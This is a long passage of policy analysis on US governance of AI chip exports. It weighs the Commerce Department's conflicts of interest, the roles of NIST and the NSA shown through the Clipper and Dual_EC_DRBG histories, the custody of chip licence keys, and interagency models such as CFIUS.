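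BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List in late November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection in Singapore. Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. The usual reason for waiting, to avoid warning a suspect, is weaker here because Megaspeed had known about the American inquiry since June 2025. If Defense and State had supported the listing for months, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says, a vote from either Commerce or Energy would have passed it.

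Lau and colleagues report that House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. The Democrats have not published a finding. A personal conflict of this kind would need a remedy such as recusal or the sale of the shares, no matter where BIS sat in the government.

### The department or the President?

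BIS's own figures suggest that policy matters more than structure. BIS says the Biden administration granted over 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, mostly Huawei and SMIC. That averages about 44 a month over four years. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16, or fewer than two a month. BIS is using these numbers to criticise the previous administration, and they do not show how many chips or other goods each licence covered. Even so, the same bureau in the same department was far stricter with these companies after the change of president, and then approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for other Chinese buyers.

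Another department would probably have made the same decision on the H200. The President had decided to allow the sales, and every department that reviews licences reports to him. It is not clear that Treasury would have resisted. When the administration allowed sales of the weaker H20 in July 2025, Treasury Secretary Bessent described the earlier restrictions as "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London" (Hawkins, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China*). BIS's annual report lists the restriction on the H20 among the year's achievements but omits that the administration reversed it three months later.

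The President's policy still left Commerce officials to choose the buyers, set quantities and check the intermediaries. A more cautious agency might have approved the same kind of chip but refused Tencent. However, how other departments voted is unknown. If Defense approved the Tencent sales, giving it more power would not have prevented them.

Commerce's structure more plausibly caused some of the other failures. BIS says it agreed in 2023 to stop removing conditions that conflicted with its guidance, which suggests the practice began before the current administration. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia's lawyer could cite permission from an official who supervised both the investigators and the office that licensed Nvidia's exports. Moving all of BIS to Treasury would preserve that arrangement unless Congress also separated the investigators from the licensing office.

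### The division of the Atomic Energy Commission

Congress has separated promotion from regulation before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and licensing its reactors. In 1961 the Commission put its regulatory staff under their own director, but the same commissioners still oversaw both jobs. Critics accused them of playing down safety problems, including doubts about emergency cooling systems, to keep reactor construction going.

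The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and its leaders no longer had to make nuclear power a commercial success. Another agency took over research and weapons production, which later passed to the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five members with fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

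The law changed more than the staff, many of whom had worked for the old commission. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the old attitude of promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulator, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with one administrator. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chair more power.

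Nuclear exports are a closer comparison with chips than reactor safety is. In 1980 the new regulator unanimously refused to license uranium fuel for India's Tarapur power station. President Carter approved the shipment anyway, using a power Congress gave presidents in 1978. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate allowed the sale by two votes. The regulator's independence did not prevent the export, but it meant Carter had to overrule the refusal publicly. An independent chip regulator might have had the same effect with the H200. Fixed terms would give its members only limited protection, as President Trump showed when he dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

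Commerce differs from the Atomic Energy Commission in two important ways. First, the atomic commissioners had a legal duty to promote the industry they licensed, while most export promotion at Commerce takes place outside BIS. The conflict between promoting and controlling exports is strongest in the Secretary's office, so Congress could reduce it without abolishing the department. Second, engineers can judge a reactor's safety largely by its design and operation, but the decision to allow a chip sale to China depends partly on what the United States wants from China, so few presidents would willingly leave it to independent commissioners.

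### Proposals for reform

More money has the widest support. The President requested it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged Congress to approve it. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* backed an earlier increase. Representative Shreve's office argued for the BIS STRENGTH Act, a bill to add staff. Bennet's (2026) *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security* describes a separate bill that would reform licensing and set up technical advisory committees.

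More money would help with inspections and testing if BIS hired the right people. Lutnick has told Congress that each enforcement agent brings in three to ten times their cost in fines. That argument may win votes, but an agency that has promised to pay for itself has a reason to prioritise large settlements rather than inspections that may find nothing wrong. Congress could reduce this risk by setting aside part of the increase for chip testing and data-centre checks, and by asking for the staffing plan that GAO recommended.

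A stronger vote for Defense would address the complaint that Commerce can ignore security advice. GAO has recommended only better consultation, which would leave the voting rules unchanged. Congress could instead require Defense's agreement to any chip sale to a company on the Pentagon's own list. Based on the dates in the released records, that rule would have covered only Tencent's 150,000 chips, or 17% of the total approved by May. If the three companies added later had already been listed, it would have covered 272,000 chips, or 31%. This veto would delay fewer harmless exports than a veto over every sale. A Defense Secretary who followed the President's policy could still agree to every sale.

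Mast wants Congress itself to review sales, and his AI Overwatch Act would let it block some of them. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that his committee approved the bill in January by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition in the White House. The bill would check the President directly, unlike extra money or a stronger vote for Defense. Past arms sales suggest the check would be weak, because a president can veto a resolution to stop a sale. Trump did so in 2019 over weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

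Congress may get more from regular disclosure. Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded records on the H200 decision in December 2025, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power* (2025), from Meeks' office. The public saw the licensing figures eleven months later. A law already requires BIS to report each year to congressional committees on licences involving the Entity List and a list of military end users, as Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* explains. That report need not include sales to companies that appear only on the Pentagon's list. Congress could extend the reporting requirement to all advanced chips and require BIS to publish quarterly totals without revealing prices.

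The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would take BIS out of Commerce and merge it with offices from other departments. That would end the Commerce Secretary's conflict between promotion and enforcement. But it would also separate BIS from NIST, and whoever took charge would have other interests to weigh. Treasury negotiates with China over trade, State wants to preserve relations with allies, and Defense might refuse harmless sales because it would get little credit for approving them.

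The Megaspeed case could justify a smaller change within Commerce. Congress could put the investigators under an official who has no part in licensing, require BIS to record every contact with companies about an open case, and let the department's inspector general see those records. An Nvidia lawyer could still offer evidence, but could not use permission from the head of licensing to approach the investigators.

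## What part should standards bodies and security services have?

NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards body, is the natural choice to write a public standard for on-chip controls. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Department know much more about the attackers those controls would have to stop. NIST and the NSA have shared responsibility for computer security since the 1980s. In that time, NIST has issued one encryption standard that openly included a way in for the government and another that is suspected of containing one. This record supports asking the security services how strong a control must be, but not letting them design it in secret or hold its keys alone.

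### The proposal for a NIST-led group

In January 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The paper proposes that the White House create a working group by executive order, with NIST in the lead. The group would work to get security functions into every data-centre AI chip under export control, with advice from engineers at companies and universities.

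| Body | Job in the proposal |
|---|---|
| NIST | Lead the group, write technical standards and model designs, coordinate outside research |
| Commerce | Reward chipmakers that add security features, and match export licences to those features |
| Homeland Security | Invite outsiders to find flaws in the chips, and help work out what attackers could do |
| Defense | Lend experts and help fund research |
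| Energy | Lend experts |
| Intelligence agencies | Lend experts and help Commerce work out what attackers could do |
| State | Negotiate shared standards with allies, together with Commerce |

The Commerce Department would name a set of security features and promise easier exports for chips that had them, for instance by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. Companies would then fund most of the engineering themselves. But licensing policy can change quickly. In 2025 the US government reversed its ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China within three months. A chipmaker would therefore be taking a real risk if it spent years developing a feature to qualify for easier exports.

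NIST's lead would also be limited, because an executive order can make it the chair, but BIS would still have to write the rule requiring chipmakers to comply.

### What has come of it

There is no public sign that any president has created the group. CNAS kept a role for NIST in its December 2024 working paper, recommending that it develop standards with industry and standards bodies. The Chip Security Act has the same aim, but its June 2026 text puts the Commerce Secretary in charge and doesn't mention NIST.

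On 26 January 2026 NIST brought companies, academics and officials together to discuss secure hardware. According to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026), participants wanted common terms, standardised testing and several levels of assurance. They also discussed guidance for AI hardware. The next day NIST held its *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop*, on tracing chips through the supply chain. The programme lists speakers from Google, Microsoft, AMD, Intel, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, but none from Nvidia.

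The traceability work mainly protects buyers from counterfeit chips and tampering. A car company wants to know that the chip in its brakes is genuine, while BIS wants to know where a genuine chip went after the sale. A unique cryptographic identity in each chip would serve both purposes, but BIS, unlike the car company, would also need the chip or an inspector to keep reporting for years.

An interagency working group on semiconductor standards already exists, chaired by a NIST official (Kahn, *Semiconductors and Microelectronics Standards Working Group Annual Report for 2024*). It reports to the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy. The President or the Commerce Secretary could ask it to take on chip security, so the government may not need a new group.

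Staffing is a bigger obstacle. *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, from rebuilding.tech, reports that NIST dismissed two-thirds of the staff who oversaw its chip research programmes. Those employees managed research funding, so their loss makes it harder for NIST to run the outside research that CNAS wants. NIST may still be able to write a standard, because its cryptographers work elsewhere in the agency.

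NIST's speed varies widely. It took almost five years to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, from 1997 to 2001, and 14 years to replace its standard for testing encryption hardware. But when a February 2013 executive order gave NIST a year to write a cybersecurity framework for power companies and other critical industries, it finished on time. That framework was voluntary, which made agreement easier. The first rule under the Chip Security Act would be due a year after enactment, so NIST could probably supply guidance for it but not a finished standard.

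NIST also has an interest in industry's success. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, describe its mission as promoting American innovation and "industrial competitiveness". NIST reports to the same Secretary as BIS and the export promoters. But companies can read and criticise a published standard, so outsiders are more likely to notice favouritism in one than in a confidential licence.

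### The case for a lead by Defense or the NSA

On-chip controls have to work even when the chip's owner is trying to defeat them. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. The NSA already deals with this problem, because it approves the encryption equipment that American forces carry, some of which an enemy may capture and take apart. It also breaks into foreign systems, so it knows which defences fail in practice. The Energy Department's laboratories have similar experience with locks for nuclear weapons and seals for arms-control inspections.

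Security services can also help estimate how much it would cost smugglers to defeat a chip's security. Suppose a smuggler spends $5 million learning how to defeat one model of chip, and can then repeat the attack on other chips of that model for nothing. Spread over 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, the attack costs $500 a chip, less than 2% of the price. If every chip instead needed $20,000 of laboratory work, smuggling would be much less attractive. The June text calls for Commerce to make an estimate of this kind, and much of the evidence about what foreign laboratories can do is likely to be classified.

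Congress has considered giving the Defense Department a larger role. Under Senator Cotton's 2025 bill, Commerce and Defense would jointly assess further security mechanisms each year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. Giving Defense the full lead would go further by letting it set the requirement.

Chipmakers might not cooperate. According to the National Academies, demand from the Department of Defense once set the pace of innovation in chips, but leading firms no longer seek the department's business and sometimes avoid it. The department's programmes for checking commercial chips also lack a comprehensive approach. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) advises the department to set up a unit with expertise in hardware cybersecurity and chip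 design, which suggests that this expertise is not yet gathered in one place.

The NSA has its own conflict of interest. It protects American systems, but it also collects foreign intelligence, and a data centre in Malaysia full of Chinese customers is an obvious target. If it found a flaw in the chips there, it would have reasons both to report the flaw and to keep it secret. Foreign buyers know about this conflict. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 because of an American bill that had not passed, and a control designed by an intelligence agency would give it much stronger grounds for suspicion. Allied governments would have to explain the same design to their own data-centre companies.

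Secrecy also causes a practical problem, because engineers at Nvidia cannot build to a requirement they are not allowed to read. If the NSA's reasons stay classified, NIST has to turn the NSA's advice into a public specification and defend it without citing the evidence. NIST had to do roughly the same with encryption.

### How NIST and the NSA came to share computer security

The two agencies were already working together in the 1970s, when NIST was still the National Bureau of Standards. The bureau wanted a public encryption standard and chose a design from IBM. The NSA persuaded IBM to accept a short key, a weakness that everyone could see, and critics suspected that the agency wanted to be able to break the code. But the design also resisted a method of attack that academics did not publish until about 1990. The NSA already knew about that attack, and its knowledge was valuable.

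In 1984 President Reagan gave the NSA a leading role in protecting government computers, including many that held no classified information. Members of Congress objected to a military intelligence agency setting rules for civilian data. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) responsibility for federal computers with sensitive but unclassified information, while the NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. The law required the bureau to draw on the NSA's technical advice where appropriate, but left the decision with the bureau.

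A memorandum between the two agencies changed this balance in 1989:

1. A working group of six, three from each agency, would review new security techniques before NIST made them public.
2. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Commerce and Defense.
3. The secretaries could refer it to the President through the National Security Council.
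4. NIST could not act until somebody had resolved the dispute.

In the 1987 Act, Congress had told NIST to consult the NSA, but the memorandum came close to requiring the NSA's agreement. The NSA could not impose a standard on NIST, but it could delay one for months by refusing to agree. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's adviser on technology, concluded that the memorandum appeared to give the NSA much more authority than the Act had. An information-security law replaced the Act in 2002 but still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

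A chip security law could have the same result. The June text gives the Defense Department only a right to be consulted, but if Commerce relied on NSA engineers, Commerce could sign a similar memorandum without asking Congress.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while letting the government listen when it had legal authority. The NSA designed the chip. NIST issued the standard in February 1994, although almost all of the 320 public comments it received were hostile.

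Every chip had its own secret key, and the government split each key between two "escrow agents", NIST and an office in the Treasury Department. With four binary digits in place of the real 80, the split worked like this:

- The chip's key is 1011.
- NIST receives a random number, 0110.
- Treasury receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the other two numbers differ.
- Anyone who compares the two halves in the same way gets back 1011.

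NIST's half alone reveals nothing, because all 16 possible keys remain equally likely. To listen to a call, investigators had to get both halves.

Splitting the keys was mathematically sound, but the choice of custodians was less convincing. NIST held half of each key and had also written the standard. Treasury held the other half, and it then included the Secret Service and the Customs Service, whose investigators might need the keys. Both custodians answered to the President. Under the Attorney General's procedures for releasing keys, a breach of the procedures would not give a defendant grounds to exclude the evidence. The split therefore protected people against one dishonest official but gave them hardly any protection against a decision by the government.

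The encryption method was also classified, so most engineers could not check it. The government let five outside experts examine it, and they found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw elsewhere in the scheme that let a dishonest user keep the chip's strong encryption and shut the government out. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes back doors in encryption, describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access, but Blaze's finding was about evasion. Evasion is the more relevant failure for AI chips, because honest owners would bear the burden of a control that smugglers could avoid.

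Only one commercial phone included the Clipper chip, according to the Center, and the government gave up on the chip. Buyers knew about the government's access and could choose something else, which they could not do with the next disputed standard.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make encryption keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which came from the NSA and used two fixed constants. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output. They did not claim that anyone had done so.

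NIST had received an earlier warning. In 2004 one of its cryptographers, John Kelsey, asked where a constant had come from. A contributor to the standard replied that the NSA had rejected generating it in a more open way, and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST kept the method in the standard anyway.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. That month NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from its draft guidance. The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published the secret number. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, later wrote that the agency should have stopped supporting the generator as soon as the researchers revealed the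 danger.

The suspected back door also appears to have helped somebody else. In December 2015 the network-equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its security products. Outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced a constant in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG, probably to read customers' traffic.

NIST asked seven outside experts to review how it made cryptographic standards, and they reported in July 2014. They wanted NIST to employ more cryptographers so that it could assess the NSA's advice itself and reject it when necessary. NIST finished new procedures in 2016. It committed to publishing the comments it receives and identifying contributions from the NSA, and it favours open competitions for important standards.

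NIST had already chosen the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, which a Belgian team won in 2000. Rival teams spent years looking for weaknesses in each other's entries. NIST had a duty to consult the NSA on both this standard, which people trust around the world, and the one it had to withdraw. The main difference was who could see the work, so NIST could reasonably use the same open process for location checks and tamper evidence. The NSA could still submit objections under its own name.

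### Could accredited laboratories test AI chips?

NIST does not test most encryption products itself. Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive unclassified data must use products that have passed the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST has run with Canada since 1995:

1. The manufacturer chooses and pays a private laboratory that NIST has accredited.
2. The laboratory tests the product against a federal standard, FIPS 140-3, at one of four security levels. Level 2 requires signs of tampering to be visible, and the higher levels require the product to detect or resist physical attack.
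3. The laboratory sends its report to NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security.
4. Officials there question the laboratory and, if they are satisfied, issue a certificate. It normally lasts five years.

The tests catch security flaws before products are certified. In NIST's early figures, laboratories found flaws in 80 of 164 products, or 49%. But certified products can still fail. In 2017 researchers found that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys for about five years, although some of the affected products had government security certification. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

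The programme's main advantage for AI chips is that it uses private laboratories, which already employ people who know how to examine secure hardware. BIS lacks the staff to test on-chip controls itself. Canada's participation also shows that two governments can rely on one certificate, which would help a chipmaker that sells in dozens of countries.

The fit is poor in other ways. A laboratory can check how a chip stores its private key, but a location check also depends on landmark servers and on the rule for interpreting delays, so somebody would have to test the whole system. Validation is also slow, and products have often waited more than a year. If a chip model sells for 24 months and validation takes 15, the chip would be certified for only the last nine months of sales unless the company applied before launch. Firmware updates could require further tests, but a company should always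 be able to fix a flaw without losing its certificate.

A manufacturer could look for the most lenient laboratory, just as a data centre could look for the most lenient auditor. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers, which raises the same problem. The government would authorise and supervise those bodies, with safeguards against their competing by lowering standards. For chips, NIST could assign the laboratory, or buy chips on the open market and retest them.

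The testing a chip needs depends on who will operate it. CNAS distinguishes minimally adversarial settings, where the operator has little reason to cheat, from covertly adversarial ones, where it would tamper secretly, and openly adversarial ones, where it would not care about being caught. An ordinary laboratory certificate might be enough for the first kind, such as an American cloud company's data centre in Japan. The other two call for tests by specialists in attacking hardware. NSA and Department of Energy engineers could run those tests and give the results to NIST.

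### Who should hold the keys?

On-chip controls rely on several keys. A chip's identity key stays inside the chip and proves which chip is replying. The firmware-signing key determines what software the chip will accept. If a government required operating licences, a licence-signing key would determine whether the chip could keep running.

Good custody of a licence-signing key has to prevent two failures. Thieves who stole the key could issue licences to smuggled chips, and if the rightful holder lost the key or refused to use it, honest owners' chips would stop when their licences ran out.

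**The manufacturer.** Nvidia already controls the firmware on its chips, so leaving the keys with the company would not require customers to trust anyone new. CNAS suggests that either the manufacturer or a regulator could renew operating licences. Nvidia is also building up staff for this kind of work. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company is creating a team for national security and global intelligence. But Nvidia would have to cut off its own customers, and its keys could be stolen. In February 2022 hackers stole two of its code-signing certificates, which did not control AI chips, and criminals used them to make malicious Windows software look like Nvidia's.

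**One agency** could hold the key. It would have no sales to protect and could answer to Congress, but its secrets could be stolen. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and the WannaCry attack that disrupted British hospitals used one of them. Foreign buyers would worry more about lawful use of the key. A president in a trade dispute could order the agency to stop renewing licences for an ally's data centres, and the ally could do nothing about it.

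Under a proposal called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", groups would make these decisions. A secure component attached to an AI chip would enforce agreed rules and could accept new ones later. Aarne, who co-wrote the NIST proposal, also worked on this idea for ARIA, a British research funding agency (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, 2025). In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the component accepts an update only if enough of the named parties approve. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) mentions a similar rule for permission to use a chip at all.

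Each party can have its own key, and the chip can count valid signatures. Nobody has to put the pieces of a key together in one place, as Clipper required. How many signatures to require matters a great deal. Suppose that in a given year each holder has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign when needed, and that these events are independent.

| Signatures required | Thieves get enough keys | Too few holders can sign |
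|---|---|---|
| One holder's | 5% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring keys from both of two holders protects very well against theft, but it nearly doubles the chance, compared with a single holder, that chips in legitimate use will stop working. Requiring three of five holders is much better on both counts. The advantage shrinks if the holders are not independent, for example if two agencies take orders from the same president or five companies store their keys in the same brand of device.

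Group custody already works for the master key of the internet's domain-name system. Since 2010 the body that coordinates internet addresses has protected this key by giving smart cards to volunteers from many countries. At each of two sites, at least three of seven volunteers must take part before anyone can use the key. In February 2020 a jammed safe delayed a scheduled use of the key by several days. The internet was unaffected because the organisers had left time to spare, and an operating-licence scheme would need a similar margin.

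Different decisions can have different approval rules. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* allows for this, and for updates that change the rules themselves. A government might let the manufacturer and one other party approve an urgent security fix, and require four of five parties to agree before a licence is denied. But someone who can install any firmware can remove the licence check or change the list of approvers, so sharing control of the licence key would achieve little if the manufacturer alone controlled the firmware.

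Rival governments would also have to trust the component itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers inspecting an existing design, developing a new one together, or using redundant parts. With redundant parts, the United States and China could each supply a security component and rely on its own. No government has adopted any of these approaches.

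### Is a mandated control a back door?

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that any control the government requires in chips gives attackers one more thing to exploit. The same chips run in American and allied data centres, so an attacker who found a flaw in the location check might learn where sensitive military or government systems are. A flaw in a shutdown function could let an attacker disable hospitals or power companies that rely on the chips. Old chips might keep their flaws for years after the rules change.

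The Center wrote this about the May 2025 bills and partly overstated them. It claimed that companies would in effect install a kill switch, but the Senate bill asked Commerce and Defense only to study ways of altering illicitly acquired chips. The U.S. Congress text of June 2026 is closer to the Center's position. It does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. Commerce must study whether later mechanisms would introduce new vulnerabilities, and must prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when it develops them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, discussing a draft of the bill, describes such safeguards as working "in theory".

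The June text also exempts chips in the United States. This only partly resolves the worry about American data centres, because a manufacturer may find it cheaper to install the same firmware on all its chips.

Supporters reply that checking a chip does not require secret access to it. CNAS argues that on-chip controls don't need hidden monitoring or a back door. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern AI chips can already prove their identity, and that location checks use this ability. The landmark server needs only public keys to check the chips' signatures, whereas Clipper depended on the government holding a secret for every device. A thief who copied everything on the server would get those keys and a list of response times, but nothing that could decrypt a customer's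 data or control a chip.

That reply is convincing about the method but less so about the software it requires. A location check still needs a program that connects to an outside server, and any such program can contain bugs. An in-person audit avoids that risk, but the records still need protection.

The Center's objection is strong for operating licences, because the issuer can stop a customer's work, although it cannot read the customer's data. Anyone who disrupts the issuer for long enough can also stop the work. Dividing the key among several holders reduces this danger but does not remove it.

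A manufacturer's assurances give a buyer in Singapore or Frankfurt little way to tell these cases apart. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore requires that third parties be able to verify how the system works. For a location check, Nvidia could publish the relevant firmware and let foreign laboratories confirm that the version on a chip matches it. The customer's program for Fleet Intelligence is already open source, but it runs on the server, so reading it does not reveal what the chip's firmware does.

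## Which arrangements lie between one agency and many?

A government can give one agency the final say over AI chips but require it to consult others, or it can have several agencies work under common rules. The US government already uses four such designs, and Congress could also create a new independent agency. The designs differ most in how they settle disagreements. The best evidence comes from the committee that screens foreign investment, which generally meets its legal deadlines for reviewing deals but whose members have struggled to agree on penalties, for which they have no timetable.

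### How the designs differ

| Design | Who decides | Who can block | Who pays | How deadlock ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency that must consult | The lead | Only the President | Mostly the lead | The lead decides |
| Committee with a lead for each case | The lead on daily matters, the committee on major ones | Any member, where the rules require consensus | Each agency pays its staff, and companies may pay for monitors | The President decides, or the case waits |
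| Joint programme | Each agency for the sites it supervises | Either agency, on changes to the common rules | Each agency | The department heads or the President decide |
| White House coordinator | The departments | Only the President | The departments, plus a small White House staff | The coordinator takes the dispute to the President |
| Independent agency | Its head, or a majority of its members | Congress or the courts | Its own budget or fees | A vote, if it has several members |

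The Chip Security Act would put Commerce in the lead but require it to consult other departments. Congress could make their advice harder to ignore by giving them 30 days to comment and requiring Commerce to answer each objection in writing, with a copy to the oversight committees. Defense would still have no veto, but Congress would know what Defense had warned about. The advising departments would also need money to hire engineers, or their comments would probably lack substance.

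### The Committee on Foreign Investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews whether foreign investments, such as takeovers of American companies, endanger national security. Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices have votes. CFIUS's annual report for 2025 and GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) describe how a case proceeds:

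1. The companies file a notice, which is voluntary for most deals.
2. Treasury circulates it, and the committee generally picks at least one other agency with relevant expertise to guide the case alongside Treasury.
3. The committee has 45 days for a review and up to 45 more for an investigation. In extraordinary circumstances it can add 15 days.
4. If it finds a risk, it can negotiate conditions with the companies, such as limits on who may see certain data.
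5. If no conditions would work, it can send the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly.

The President must therefore decide on a deal within 105 days of the start of the review, or 120 with the extension. The President has no such deadline for a disputed chip licence.

Few disputes reach the president. From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices, and presidents decided only nine cases. Companies withdrew 536 notices during the investigation, often because they had learned of a security risk from the committee and wanted more time to consider its conditions. So companies usually end the deadlock themselves by accepting the conditions or giving up the deal.

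The deadlines make CFIUS look faster than it is. In 2025, investigations ended an average of 82.8 days after the review began. But the deadline restarts when a company withdraws a notice and refiles it. If a company withdraws on day 85 and refiles at once, the committee can take another 90 days, and the 175-day deal appears in the figures as two cases that both met the deadline. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes that companies withdrew and refiled 25% of notices in 2025, up from 18% in 2023. Lapses in government funding also stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total on cases filed in 2025, and the official averages leave out such days.

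### Enforcement without a deadline

When CFIUS approves a deal with conditions, Treasury names one or more agencies to check that the company meets them. Defense handles the most agreements. Since 2019, Treasury has made itself co-lead on every new agreement to coordinate the work. Before that, it had only a minor role in monitoring because it often lacked the expertise or staff.

The agencies save money by making companies do much of the checking. An agreement can require the company to hire a security officer whom the government approves, or to pay for an outside auditor or monitor. Of the 19 agreements GAO read, eight provided for outside auditors or monitors and 16 gave the government a right to inspect. Officials can reject an auditor the company proposes. For AI chips, the same power would let officials stop a data centre from choosing a friendly auditor.

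When a company breaks its conditions, the lead agencies can agree with it on a plan to fix the problem, but a fine needs the consent of every CFIUS member. Officials told GAO that members had trouble reaching consensus on some cases, which delayed action and took up staff time. They blamed the lack of a written procedure. Treasury's published guidelines did not explain how to settle a disagreement or how long each step should take. By October 2023, CFIUS had publicly reported only two fines for breaking conditions, of $1 million and $750,000.

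GAO recommended a written procedure in April 2024. A year later Treasury had drafted one, but the committee had not yet reached consensus on adopting it, according to GAO's record of the recommendation. The committee did agree on a separate procedure for ending agreements that no longer serve a purpose. Every two years, it will consider whether to end each agreement.

The audit also found that the agencies monitored agreements differently. A 2018 law requires a plan for monitoring each agreement. Energy wrote a detailed plan for every one. Homeland Security wrote none, because it thought the agreement and its own guidance were enough. Justice officials believed Treasury kept the plans for everybody. Agencies also recorded violations in different ways, which made it hard for Treasury to count them. Some of this has improved. CFIUS reports that every active agreement that took effect in 2025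 has a plan.

Monitoring has meanwhile declined. At the end of 2025 the committee was overseeing 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six. In 2024 they made 79 visits and the committee imposed five civil penalties, according to the law firm Wiley Rein. The autumn government shutdown lasted about six weeks, too short to explain the drop in visits by itself. Paul Rosen, a senior Treasury official under President Biden, had told companies to expect more visits and said that Treasury had nearly doubled its team, according to MLex (2026).

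There may also be gaps between CFIUS and its member agencies. The Defense Department has separate rules for contractors under foreign ownership that handle classified work. A Senate Banking Committee (2025) letter requested an audit of how those rules fit with CFIUS agreements, including any "regulatory blind spots". The letter does not establish that such blind spots exist, but GAO reported in 2018 that Defense faced challenges in developing and monitoring its agreements.

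For chips, this design is attractive mainly because different agencies can lead on different problems. The Energy Department could lead on a suspected hardware attack, and the Commerce Department on a false buyer. The CFIUS record suggests that Congress should also set a time limit for enforcement and let a majority impose a fine.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold "select agents", dangerous germs and toxins such as the Ebola virus and anthrax bacteria. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in the health department, runs it with the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service, in the agriculture department. Each agency supervises some of the laboratories, under closely matching rules. Anthrax threatens both people and livestock, but a laboratory that studies it can register with either agency and deal only with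 that one.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) examined the programme when it covered 276 laboratories. The auditors found weaknesses that common rules had not prevented:

- The programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it inspected, since both departments also run laboratories of their own. It had not assessed the risk this created.
- It had not formally worked out which activities were most dangerous, so inspectors may have spent their time on the wrong ones.
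- It had hired more experts but still had gaps in staff and training.
- The two agencies had no joint strategic plan. They had started on one during the audit, but it did not cover staffing.

*GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs*, a news report from the infectious-disease research centre CIDRAP, reports lapses in all five areas that GAO uses to judge oversight. Both departments accepted the recommendations, according to GAO's later testimony, *High-Containment Laboratories*.

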